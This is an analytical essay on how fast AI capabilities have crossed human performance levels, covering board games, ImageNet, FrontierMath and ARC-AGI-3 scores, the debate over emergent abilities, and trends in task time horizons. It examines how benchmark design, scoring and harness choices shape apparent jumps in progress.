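The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs had overtaken human beginners by 1987. According to AI Impacts, they then took about 25 years to cover most of the range of human ranks. Grace's rating data end in 2013. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, so the last part of the range took at most about four years.

The ranks alone don't show that progress accelerated, because the top ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones. A result that Grace uses to date the crossing is better evidence. In October 2017 a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 363 points, gained in five months. Chess programs took more than eight years to gain as much. A match between two versions of one program may exaggerate how much stronger the new version would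 be against people, but the difference in pace is too large for that to explain all of it.

A single program can cross the range even faster. Techyes (2017) reported that AlphaZero, a descendant of AlphaGo, needed eight hours of playing against itself to surpass the version that had first beaten the human champion. The eight hours cover only the training time of a finished method, which researchers had needed decades to develop. Those decades matter more for estimating how long a profession will have to adapt to AI, while the eight hours matter to a developer deciding how often to test a system during training.

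#### Recognising pictures

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows a pattern closer to Bostrom's. A system gets five guesses to identify what is in a picture, and only one has to be right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that AI took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to reach that of a trained one.

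One likely reason is that even untrained people are very good at recognising objects. An AI has to overcome most of the difficulty before it matches a human beginner, whereas a beginner at chess is close to the bottom of the scale. The width of the human range therefore depends on the skill, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom may be right about abilities that almost everyone has. The ImageNet figure also has a modest upper end, since the trained person had practised the test but was not a world champion.

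AI Impacts concedes that most of its examples, including the best-documented ones, are board games. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes an attempt to extend the work to other tasks, but researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so nobody could say when those programs had reached the level of a beginner or an average person.

### From 2% to saturation in mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of original, unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. Tiers 1 to 3 form the base set, and Tier 4 is a smaller collection of exceptionally hard problems. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the tiers range from undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the harder ones take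 several days. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, also from Epoch AI, mentions weeks for Tier 4 problems.

The AI system can run code while it works. It submits a short program that returns the answer and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. It doesn't have to prove its answer, so a correct answer from an incomplete argument gets full marks.

When the FrontierMath benchmark appeared in late 2024, AI solved about 2% of its problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* by He (2026), who wrote some of them. By early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 50% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Progress on Tier 4 was even faster.

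| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | Original |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | Original |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The first and last scores come from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Two of the 43 problems in the corrected set are public and don't count, so 97.6% means 40 of the remaining 41. GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after 14 months, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best systems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes an earlier Epoch AI description of some Tier 4 problems as "potentially remaining unsolved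 by AI for decades".

#### The corrected problems

The test changed between the last two rows of the table. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% of the original set contained errors. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

If all 19 of those Tier 4 problems had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original set. Some of the errors were probably less serious, so the real limit was likely higher. Still, part of the rise from 48% to 97.6% came from better problems rather than better AI. An earlier change had a smaller effect. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the old answers.

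OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to many of the problems, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI checked this by comparing scores on those problems with scores on problems it had withheld. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of those OpenAI could see. On Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. The Tier 4 result makes a large unfair advantage unlikely, but with only 20 withheld problems and 28 others, the comparison could easily miss a small one.

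#### Problems nobody has solved

A score near 100% on Tier 4 shows that AI can find answers that specialists already know. Leading mathematicians also solve problems whose answers nobody knows, and Epoch AI tested in the same month whether AI can do this too. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has catalogued 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and 652 of them are still open. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a benchmark of 68 that Bloom considered important and difficult.

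Five models each got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with $300 of computation and 72 hours per attempt. To solve a problem, a model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

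The 3% score understates the model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge project of its own. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The low score is also not evidence that the model is below human experts. By definition, people had solved none of the 68 problems, so the model solved two that no mathematician had. But there is no human baseline, because no group of mathematicians has spent three days on each of the 68 problems.

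OpenAI's later results are more striking but harder to interpret. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. One commentator considers 2026 perhaps the most dramatic year in mathematics since Euclid. A count of successes doesn't give a success rate, though, and in September Epoch AI had complained that AI companies disclosed little about the experiments behind their best mathematical results.

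### Other expert baselines

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, published in July 2026, collects similar cases from other fields and concludes that AI repeatedly took one to two years to go from well below the expert baseline to at or above it. In late 2023, experts scored 65% on the full set of GPQA, a graduate science test, and the best model scored 39%. About a year later, the best model reached roughly 88%.

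In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was a silver-medal score, but the systems needed days of computation, and experts first had to translate the problems into formal language. In 2025, another DeepMind system scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit. This is the strongest of the examples because the problems were new and the organisers certified the result.

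The medical example is much weaker. A system scored 80 to 85.5% on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them search the internet or ask colleagues. Specialists with their usual resources would be a fairer comparison for a claim about experts. The researchers were also affiliated with Microsoft and were testing a Microsoft system.

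*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also lists tests on which people were ahead, but several of those figures are old. In 2023, people scored 92% on GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants, and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15%. The paper also cites GDPval's first results, which newer models have far surpassed. On TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, the best agents completed about 30% of the 175 tasks on their own.

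AI trailed people on one test of novel visual puzzles through a year of intense effort, but closed most of the gap on a harder successor within six months. On the first test, ARC-AGI-2, 62% of recorded human attempts succeeded, typically in about two minutes, while AI scored below 5% when the test appeared in 2025 and was still far behind at the end of the year. People can solve every environment in the successor, ARC-AGI-3. The best AI score on it rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI.

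### Why recent crossings look faster than the old ones

One to two years is a small fraction of the 49 years that chess took, but the two periods have different starting points. AI Impacts counts from beginner level, while the figure for a modern benchmark counts from its publication, when the best models may already be far beyond a beginner. For example, the model that scored 39% on GPQA already had more scientific knowledge than most adults.

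Progress in mathematics can be roughly measured from an earlier starting point. Google DeepMind researchers rated the general language models of September 2023 as "Emerging" in mathematics, roughly the level of an unskilled adult. Three years later, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of Tier 4. This progress was still more than ten times as fast as in chess, so the difference in starting points explains only part of the contrast.

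The choice of tasks also favours short crossings. A study of completed crossings leaves out skills in which AI has not yet reached top-expert level. Suppose AI starts on ten skills at the same time and needs two years to cross the human range in two of them and 30 years in the other eight. After five years, a researcher would find two completed crossings and report an average of two years, although the average for all ten skills is about 24. Benchmark designers add to the problem when they choose tasks that a computer can grade and on which AI is already improving. Robots that handle objects have been within the human range for years without reaching the top, and such comparisons rarely include them.

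How a benchmark selects its problems can also hide progress. FrontierMath has a separate set of open problems, and its designers remove each problem once someone solves it. A score on the remaining problems would stay low even if AI solved one every month.

Measured performance also depends on how many attempts a system gets at each problem. A system with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. Real attempts are far from independent. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, but only one problem that no other run in the analysis had solved. A web search tool made more difference. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with one, solved 14 problems that no other system did.

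On the Erdős problems, extra attempts with larger budgets raised the number solved from two to five, at about eleven times the cost. A developer could present that as progress from 3% to 7%, even though the model was the same, so Epoch AI left the extra attempts out of the official score. Companies also don't always test under the same conditions as outsiders. When OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores differed from Epoch AI's, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation or a different selection of problems.

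A test with a maximum score can make AI appear to have reached top-expert level before it has. FrontierMath scores can no longer be used to tell whether one system is better at mathematics than another, let alone whether either matches the best living mathematician. Chess avoids this problem because its ratings have no known upper limit. If the hardest available chess test had been to beat a 2200-rated professional, programs improving at the average pace would have passed it around 1990, and observers would have announced some 16 years too early that programs had reached the top of the human range.

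## Whether progress between tiers is smooth or sudden

On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best AI score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. That looks like a jump, but a score can rise this fast while the ability behind it improves steadily. Three things can change suddenly, and they need not change together:

- a system's ability, such as how reliably it carries out one step of a task
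- its score on a test
- its usefulness to the people who might employ it

Evaluators can anticipate a sudden jump in score by tracking a finer measure, such as the error rate per step, but only if the underlying ability is improving gradually.

### How steady gains produce sudden scores

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of ten. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time.

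| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An evaluator who used only the 50-step task would see almost no successes until reliability reached about 95%, and then what looked like a breakthrough. Going from 95% to 99% is harder than it looks, because the system has to make mistakes a fifth as often. The steps in real tasks are rarely independent, and a system can sometimes fix its own errors. If the 90% system noticed and fixed half of its mistakes, its success rate on the ten-step task would rise from 35% to 60%.

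Cut-offs have a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes tests that turn a continuous score Z into a yes or no by asking whether it exceeds a threshold τ. The test then reports only the share of cases above the threshold:

A = P(Z > τ)

For example, suppose the quality of a system's work across tasks follows a bell curve, and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average. If average quality rises by half a standard deviation every six months, the share of tasks above the threshold rises from 2.3% to 6.7%, 15.9%, 30.9% and then 50%. Quality improves steadily, but the share gains about 4 percentage points in the first six months and 19 in the fourth. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, which rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, is also a share above a threshold, so it may exaggerate how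 suddenly Claude improved.

A steady trend can also pass a human reference level within weeks. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If the speed-up grew at a constant percentage rate over those 11 months, it rose from 3 times to the researcher's 4 times in about five weeks.

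### When usefulness jumps

Office work in GDPval is one example of a threshold in usefulness. Generating and reviewing GPT-5's version of a task took about 28% as long as doing the task without AI, so trying the AI first saves time only if its work is good enough in more than 28% of cases. Crossing that threshold changes little, because at 30% the saving is only about 2% of the time the task takes without AI.

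A much bigger change comes when people stop checking the system's work. For a system that never failed, dropping the review would raise the speed-up from 3.6 times to about 90 times, even if the system's ability stayed the same. Conversely, a rule that requires human review can hold usefulness down for years while ability rises.

### The debate on emergent abilities

Researchers have argued for years about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. The dispute began when developers improved models mainly by making them larger, and most of the evidence comes from models that are small or old by today's standards.

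*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), when they did far better. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters to rise above that level. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, models trained with about 10²² calculations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

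Such a threshold can mislead researchers about what a method can achieve. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance without a significant design change, using about eight times as much training computation.

#### The objection about metrics

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) right with probability p, and a test requires L correct tokens in a row, accuracy is roughly p to the power of L, as in the ten-step calculation. Accuracy on long answers can therefore rise sharply while p rises gradually.

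"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. Ability seemed to appear suddenly when only exact answers counted, but performance improved smoothly with model size when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits. The paper also used more test questions, because a small test can't detect a low success rate. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time will get a five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

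More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the answer, and the other gave a point only if the model rated the correct option as most likely. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

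Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. They found that even while models were too small to score above chance, they assigned higher probabilities to the right answers as they grew. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tests. However, multiple-choice scoring also marks each answer as either right or wrong, so those jumps don't show that the underlying progress was sudden.

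#### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss rather than size. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size.

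On eight of the tests, performance improved as soon as loss began to fall. On the other four (two broad exams and two sets of mathematics problems), models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold on the exams remained when Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer. This is good evidence that some abilities have a real threshold. But beyond it, performance climbed gradually rather than jumping from beginner to expert level.

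In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied the role of chance. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, each giving the run a different arbitrary starting point. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned to handle longer sums and a group that had not, with few in between. The split remained when they measured error on a continuous scale.

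As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A developer who trains one model of each size sees only one of the possible results at that size. If the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five sizes, the developer will probably see a sudden breakthrough, at a size that depends on luck. However, successful runs first appeared abruptly, when the models reached a minimum size, such as three layers.

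Zhao and colleagues found the same split on MMLU when they retrained a small language model 80 times, resetting part of it each time. With MMLU questions making up 10% of the training text, one group of runs scored near 0% and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models in the low-scoring group couldn't answer in the multiple-choice format. The sudden improvement therefore came mostly from learning how to answer such questions rather than from gaining professional knowledge.

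*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced some sudden jumps in capability to the learning of attention patterns, which determine which earlier parts of a text a language model draws on. To continue a repeated sequence of numbers, for example, a model has to look back to what followed the current number the last time it appeared. The study used versions of small models saved at 154 points in training, with ten random seeds for each size. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next, just as the model learned the relevant attention pattern.

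They then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 parts of the later version into the earlier one, which gave the earlier version most of the new ability. This is stronger evidence that the patterns produce the ability than the two appearing at the same time. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average, and all ten runs at the two largest sizes learned to continue the sequence. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, less than 1% of GPT-3's 175 billion, and each task required only one correct token.

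#### How common smooth improvement is

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On some of the other 28, results were too noisy to reveal a pattern or showed no trend, and on others larger models did worse, so these 28 can't all be counted as sudden jumps.

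The pattern could also depend on how a study set up the test. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, partly because the studies offered different numbers of answer choices. Forecasters who extrapolate from scores on a single test can therefore be wrong even when no ability has appeared suddenly.

### Why sudden skills can make a smooth trend

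A job requires many skills, and AI may not acquire them all at the same time. Suppose a job requires 100 skills, and AI acquires each one overnight, at a random time within five years. The share of the job's skills that AI has would rise by about 20 percentage points a year, with no visible jump.

An employer who needs all 100 skills in one system, however, would probably have to wait until the last few weeks. Six months before the end, AI would have about 90 of the skills on average, but the chance that it had all 100 would be less than 1 in 30,000. Whether a tier requires most of a job or all of it can therefore determine whether AI reaches the tier gradually or suddenly, even if the underlying progress is the same.

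### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the largest study of this question on ordinary work. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks. In a "rising tide", it improves on tasks of all lengths at once. To tell them apart, the researchers measured how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A steep fall points to a crashing wave, because a small improvement then moves a whole group of tasks from failure to success.

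#### How the study worked

The group started with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, the US database of occupations. They used GPT-4 to select the ones where a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and GPT-5 to write realistic examples. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples. Five models, out of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example in at most 700 words.

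People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. The researchers discarded about 43% of the original data because of failed attention checks, implausible answers and similar problems. After collecting replacements, they had 60,845 ratings.

| Rating needed | Meaning | Share of answers that reached it |
|---|---|---|
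| 7 or more | Usable without edits, meets the minimum | 60% |
| 8 or more | At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

For the lowest of these standards, each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27. The next table compares success rates from this curve with those from a steeper one, which has the slope of −1.08 that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's software tasks. Both curves are set to pass through 50% at 100 hours so that they can be compared.

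| Human time | MIT slope (−0.27) | METR slope (−1.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 90% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 50% |

The slope was clearly negative in 11 of 22 job families, ranging from −0.14 for office support to −0.39 for personal care. In the other 11, including law, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although some of those families had few ratings. Law had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, and installation and repair had the highest, 69% (for the parts of those jobs that involve text).

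Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on tasks of all lengths. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Larger models, by contrast, had their biggest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks.

#### Why one trend has two speeds

Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task AI could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. They also report that the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. The first figure sounds explosive and the second rather slow, but both come from one equation for the best models:

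log-odds of success = 0.438 + 0.411 × R − 0.308 × log₁₀(T)

R is the model's release date in years since January 2023, and T is the time a human takes to do the task. Measuring T in minutes fits the reported success rates.

The doubling time comes from the last two terms. A tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds by 0.308, so a doubling lowers them by 0.093 (0.308 × log₁₀2). Newer models gain 0.411 in log-odds a year, enough to offset one doubling in 0.226 years (0.093 / 0.411), or 2.7 months.

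For the failure rate, task length stays fixed. A gain of 0.411 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5 each year. Starting from 60%, the odds go from 1.5 to 2.26, which is a success rate of 69%. The failure rate has fallen from 40% to 31%. In general, with a success rate p, the time to halve the failure rate at the current pace is

ln 2 / (0.411 × p)

This gives 2.8 years at a success rate of 61% and 2.2 years at 77%.

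The doubling time is short because the curve is nearly flat, so a small rise moves the point where it crosses 60% a long way to the right. With the same yearly gain on every task but a steeper slope of −1.08, task length would double every 9.5 months instead of every 2.7. Doubling times from curves with different slopes are therefore not comparable, and Mertens and colleagues sensibly prefer the change in success rates as a measure.

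The two measures can move in opposite directions. For work better than an average worker's, the doubling time falls to 1.6 months, while the time to halve the failure rate rises to 3.2–4.5 years.

#### Why METR's curve is steeper

The contrast with METR is probably greater for individual models than the figures of −0.27 and −1.08 suggest. METR's 80% time horizons are a sixth to a quarter as long as its 50% horizons, which implies that a single model's log-odds of success fall by 1.8 to 2.3 for each tenfold increase in task length. Combining strong and weak models in one curve, as the MIT group did for its main estimate, tends to flatten the curve. But when the group fitted a separate curve to each model in its data, most were still flat.

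The researchers ruled out two other simple explanations. The first is that METR's suite includes tasks that take only a few seconds, but leaving out the shortest tasks changes the suite's slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. The second is that workers may misjudge how long a task takes, which would also flatten the curve, but their estimates would have to be wrong by a median factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

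The kind of task is a better explanation. In METR's tasks, one wrong step often ruins the result, and longer tasks have more steps to get wrong. A longer report may simply have more sections, and one weak section needn't spoil the rest. Mertens and colleagues show that the slope can be interpreted as a measure of how quickly the number of dependent steps grows with task length.

The selection of tasks may also have contributed. Each MIT example was about 150 words and had to contain all the information the model needed. If a worker would spend 40 hours on a similar task, much of that time might go on finding information, opening files and talking to colleagues, none of which the AI had to do. The study therefore can't show how well AI would manage the full 40 hours. But agents on the Remote Labor Index do work with real files, and their success rates didn't fall with project length either.

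Grading could also matter. METR's software checks whether a program works, while a reader may accept a plausible answer that would fail in use. Random rating mistakes would also flatten the curve by pushing all success rates towards the middle. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, since the slope was almost identical for raters who passed every attention check and those who failed one. But attentive raters can also miss errors, and no one tested the answers in use.

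The study is good evidence for a rising tide in self-contained written work, but weaker evidence for one in whole jobs. The newest models it tested date from August 2025, so its success rates understate what current systems can do. On its fitted trend, the best models of October 2026 would have a success rate of about 80% on tasks of an hour and a half.

If the trend continued, success rates at the minimum standard would reach 88 to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because they expect limits on computing power to slow progress. This projection may be too low for other kinds of work.

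### How long a wave takes to break

Log-odds let us compare the pace of progress on very different tests. A system has to gain 4.4 in log-odds to raise its success rate from 10% to 90%. The table below shows how long that gain would take at several recent rates of progress.

Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding problems rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A Claude model judged whether each session succeeded, and shifts in what staff ask for can also change the rate. The cybersecurity figures are the UK AI Security Institute's averages for apprentice-level tasks.

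| Work | Change | Gain in log-odds per year | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written work (MIT) | 60% to just over 70% in 15 months | 0.4 | 11 years |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity | Just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in 2025 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 3 to 4 years |
| Software tasks (METR) | Time horizon doubles every four months | 1.6 to 2.1 | 2 to 3 years |
| Open-ended coding at Anthropic | 26% to 76% in six months | 4.4 | 1 year |
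| ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, standard harness | 0.5% to 62.7% in six months | 12 | 5 months |

The last row treats ARC-AGI-3 scores as success rates, which is a simplification. The table also mixes averages over many models with results from the best model. But these problems are too small to explain the differences. Performance on METR's software tasks improved four to five times as fast as performance on written work, even though the time horizon for the software tasks took longer to double.

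Whether five months counts as sudden depends on who has to respond. A company could retrain some of its staff in a year, but a university can't redesign a degree and graduate its first students in that time. This evidence suggests that "wave" and "tide" are two ends of a range rather than rival theories. The same AI systems can be near one end in puzzles and near the other in office writing.

The choice of tasks may explain some of the differences. The MIT tasks came from a list of ordinary work drawn up for other purposes, so they are less likely to overstate the pace of progress than a benchmark that gives developers a clear target.

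### Whether the trend has broken

A trend can also change speed. METR's published time horizons give these rough doubling times:

| Period | 50% time horizon | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 seconds to 4 minutes | 7 months |
| GPT-4 to o1 (December 2024) | 4 to 40 minutes | 6 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 40 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes | 4.5 months |
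| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 3 hours to 12 hours | 3 months |

The last row uses METR's later estimate for GPT-5. Growth has clearly become faster since the early years, but the latest change is much less certain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, so even if the GPT-5 figure is exactly right, the doubling time since GPT-5 could be anywhere from just over one month to eight months.

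Anthropic describes the same history as a change from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. In its examples, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. These examples don't show acceleration, since task length grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. GPT-4 had also reached four minutes a year before Opus 3, so a comparison that began with GPT-4 would include a year with almost no growth. The choice of models can make the same trend appear to speed up or slow down.

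Anthropic also says that it has "not yet seen that curve bend", meaning that progress has not slowed. But the curve has bent upwards, because its doubling time has fallen from seven months to four. A forecaster who had trusted the older trend would have been much too cautious. Over two years, the time horizon grows about elevenfold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four.

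The Epoch Capabilities Index also shows progress accelerating. It rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, an average of ten points a year, and the AI Futures Project puts its current rise at 15 points a year. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to about April 2024. Because the index combines many benchmarks, a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to have caused the change. But METR's tasks and the index measure many of the same models and partly the same skills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

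The UK AI Security Institute's figures for apprentice-level tasks show fast progress in cybersecurity. But there are only two data points, so they give an average pace and can't show a break in the trend.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on one day

A change in testing conditions can look like a jump in ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. Both scores were for the same model and came out on the same day.

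The second harness raised the score by about 6.4 in log-odds. The best score with the standard harness had risen by 5.8 in the six months since the test appeared, so by this measure changing the harness made a bigger difference than half a year of new models. A line from March's best score of 0.5% to September's 99.9% would combine both effects. The models available in March might also have scored higher with a more suitable harness.

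The higher score still matters for estimating usefulness, since a customer can benefit as much from a better harness (the software around a model) as from a better model. Users could also gain a new ability without further training if someone improves the harness around a model they already have. Safety evaluators who test a model once, before its release, could miss such a change.

### Telling a faster trend from a jump

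After a jump, progress continues at its old rate from a higher level, whereas with a faster trend the gap above the old trend keeps growing. The two can look identical at first, as in this invented example, where a company releases a model every four months and its index score normally rises by five points each time.

| Release | Old trend | One jump | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
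| 2 | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| 3 | 160 | 165 | 165 |
| 4 | 165 | 170 | 175 |
| 5 | 170 | 175 | 185 |

At the third release, nobody could tell a jump from a faster trend. At the fourth, the scores they predict differ by five points, but Epoch AI's scores for recent models have a margin of error of about three points either way, so the answer might still be unclear. By the fifth, the difference is ten points. Observers would have to wait about eight months after the surprising result to know which had happened. If a forecaster assumed a jump when the trend had become faster, their forecasts would be further off with each release.

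Scores from older and newer models are comparable only if evaluators keep the tasks, the harness and the scoring the same, or rerun the older models under the new conditions. Partial credit and error rates per step would help, because they can reveal improvement that an all-or-nothing score hides. Evaluators should also check whether a surprising result appears on several unrelated tests, since a flaw in one test can't raise the scores on the others.

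Even then, the gaps between releases limit what outsiders can learn. If a developer publishes two models six months apart, a new skill in the second could have grown throughout that time or appeared in a single day of training. The developer can find out by testing versions saved during training, as Baherwani and colleagues did with their small models. Repeating a full training run with other random seeds would show whether luck played a part, but this costs far too much for models as large as the leading ones.
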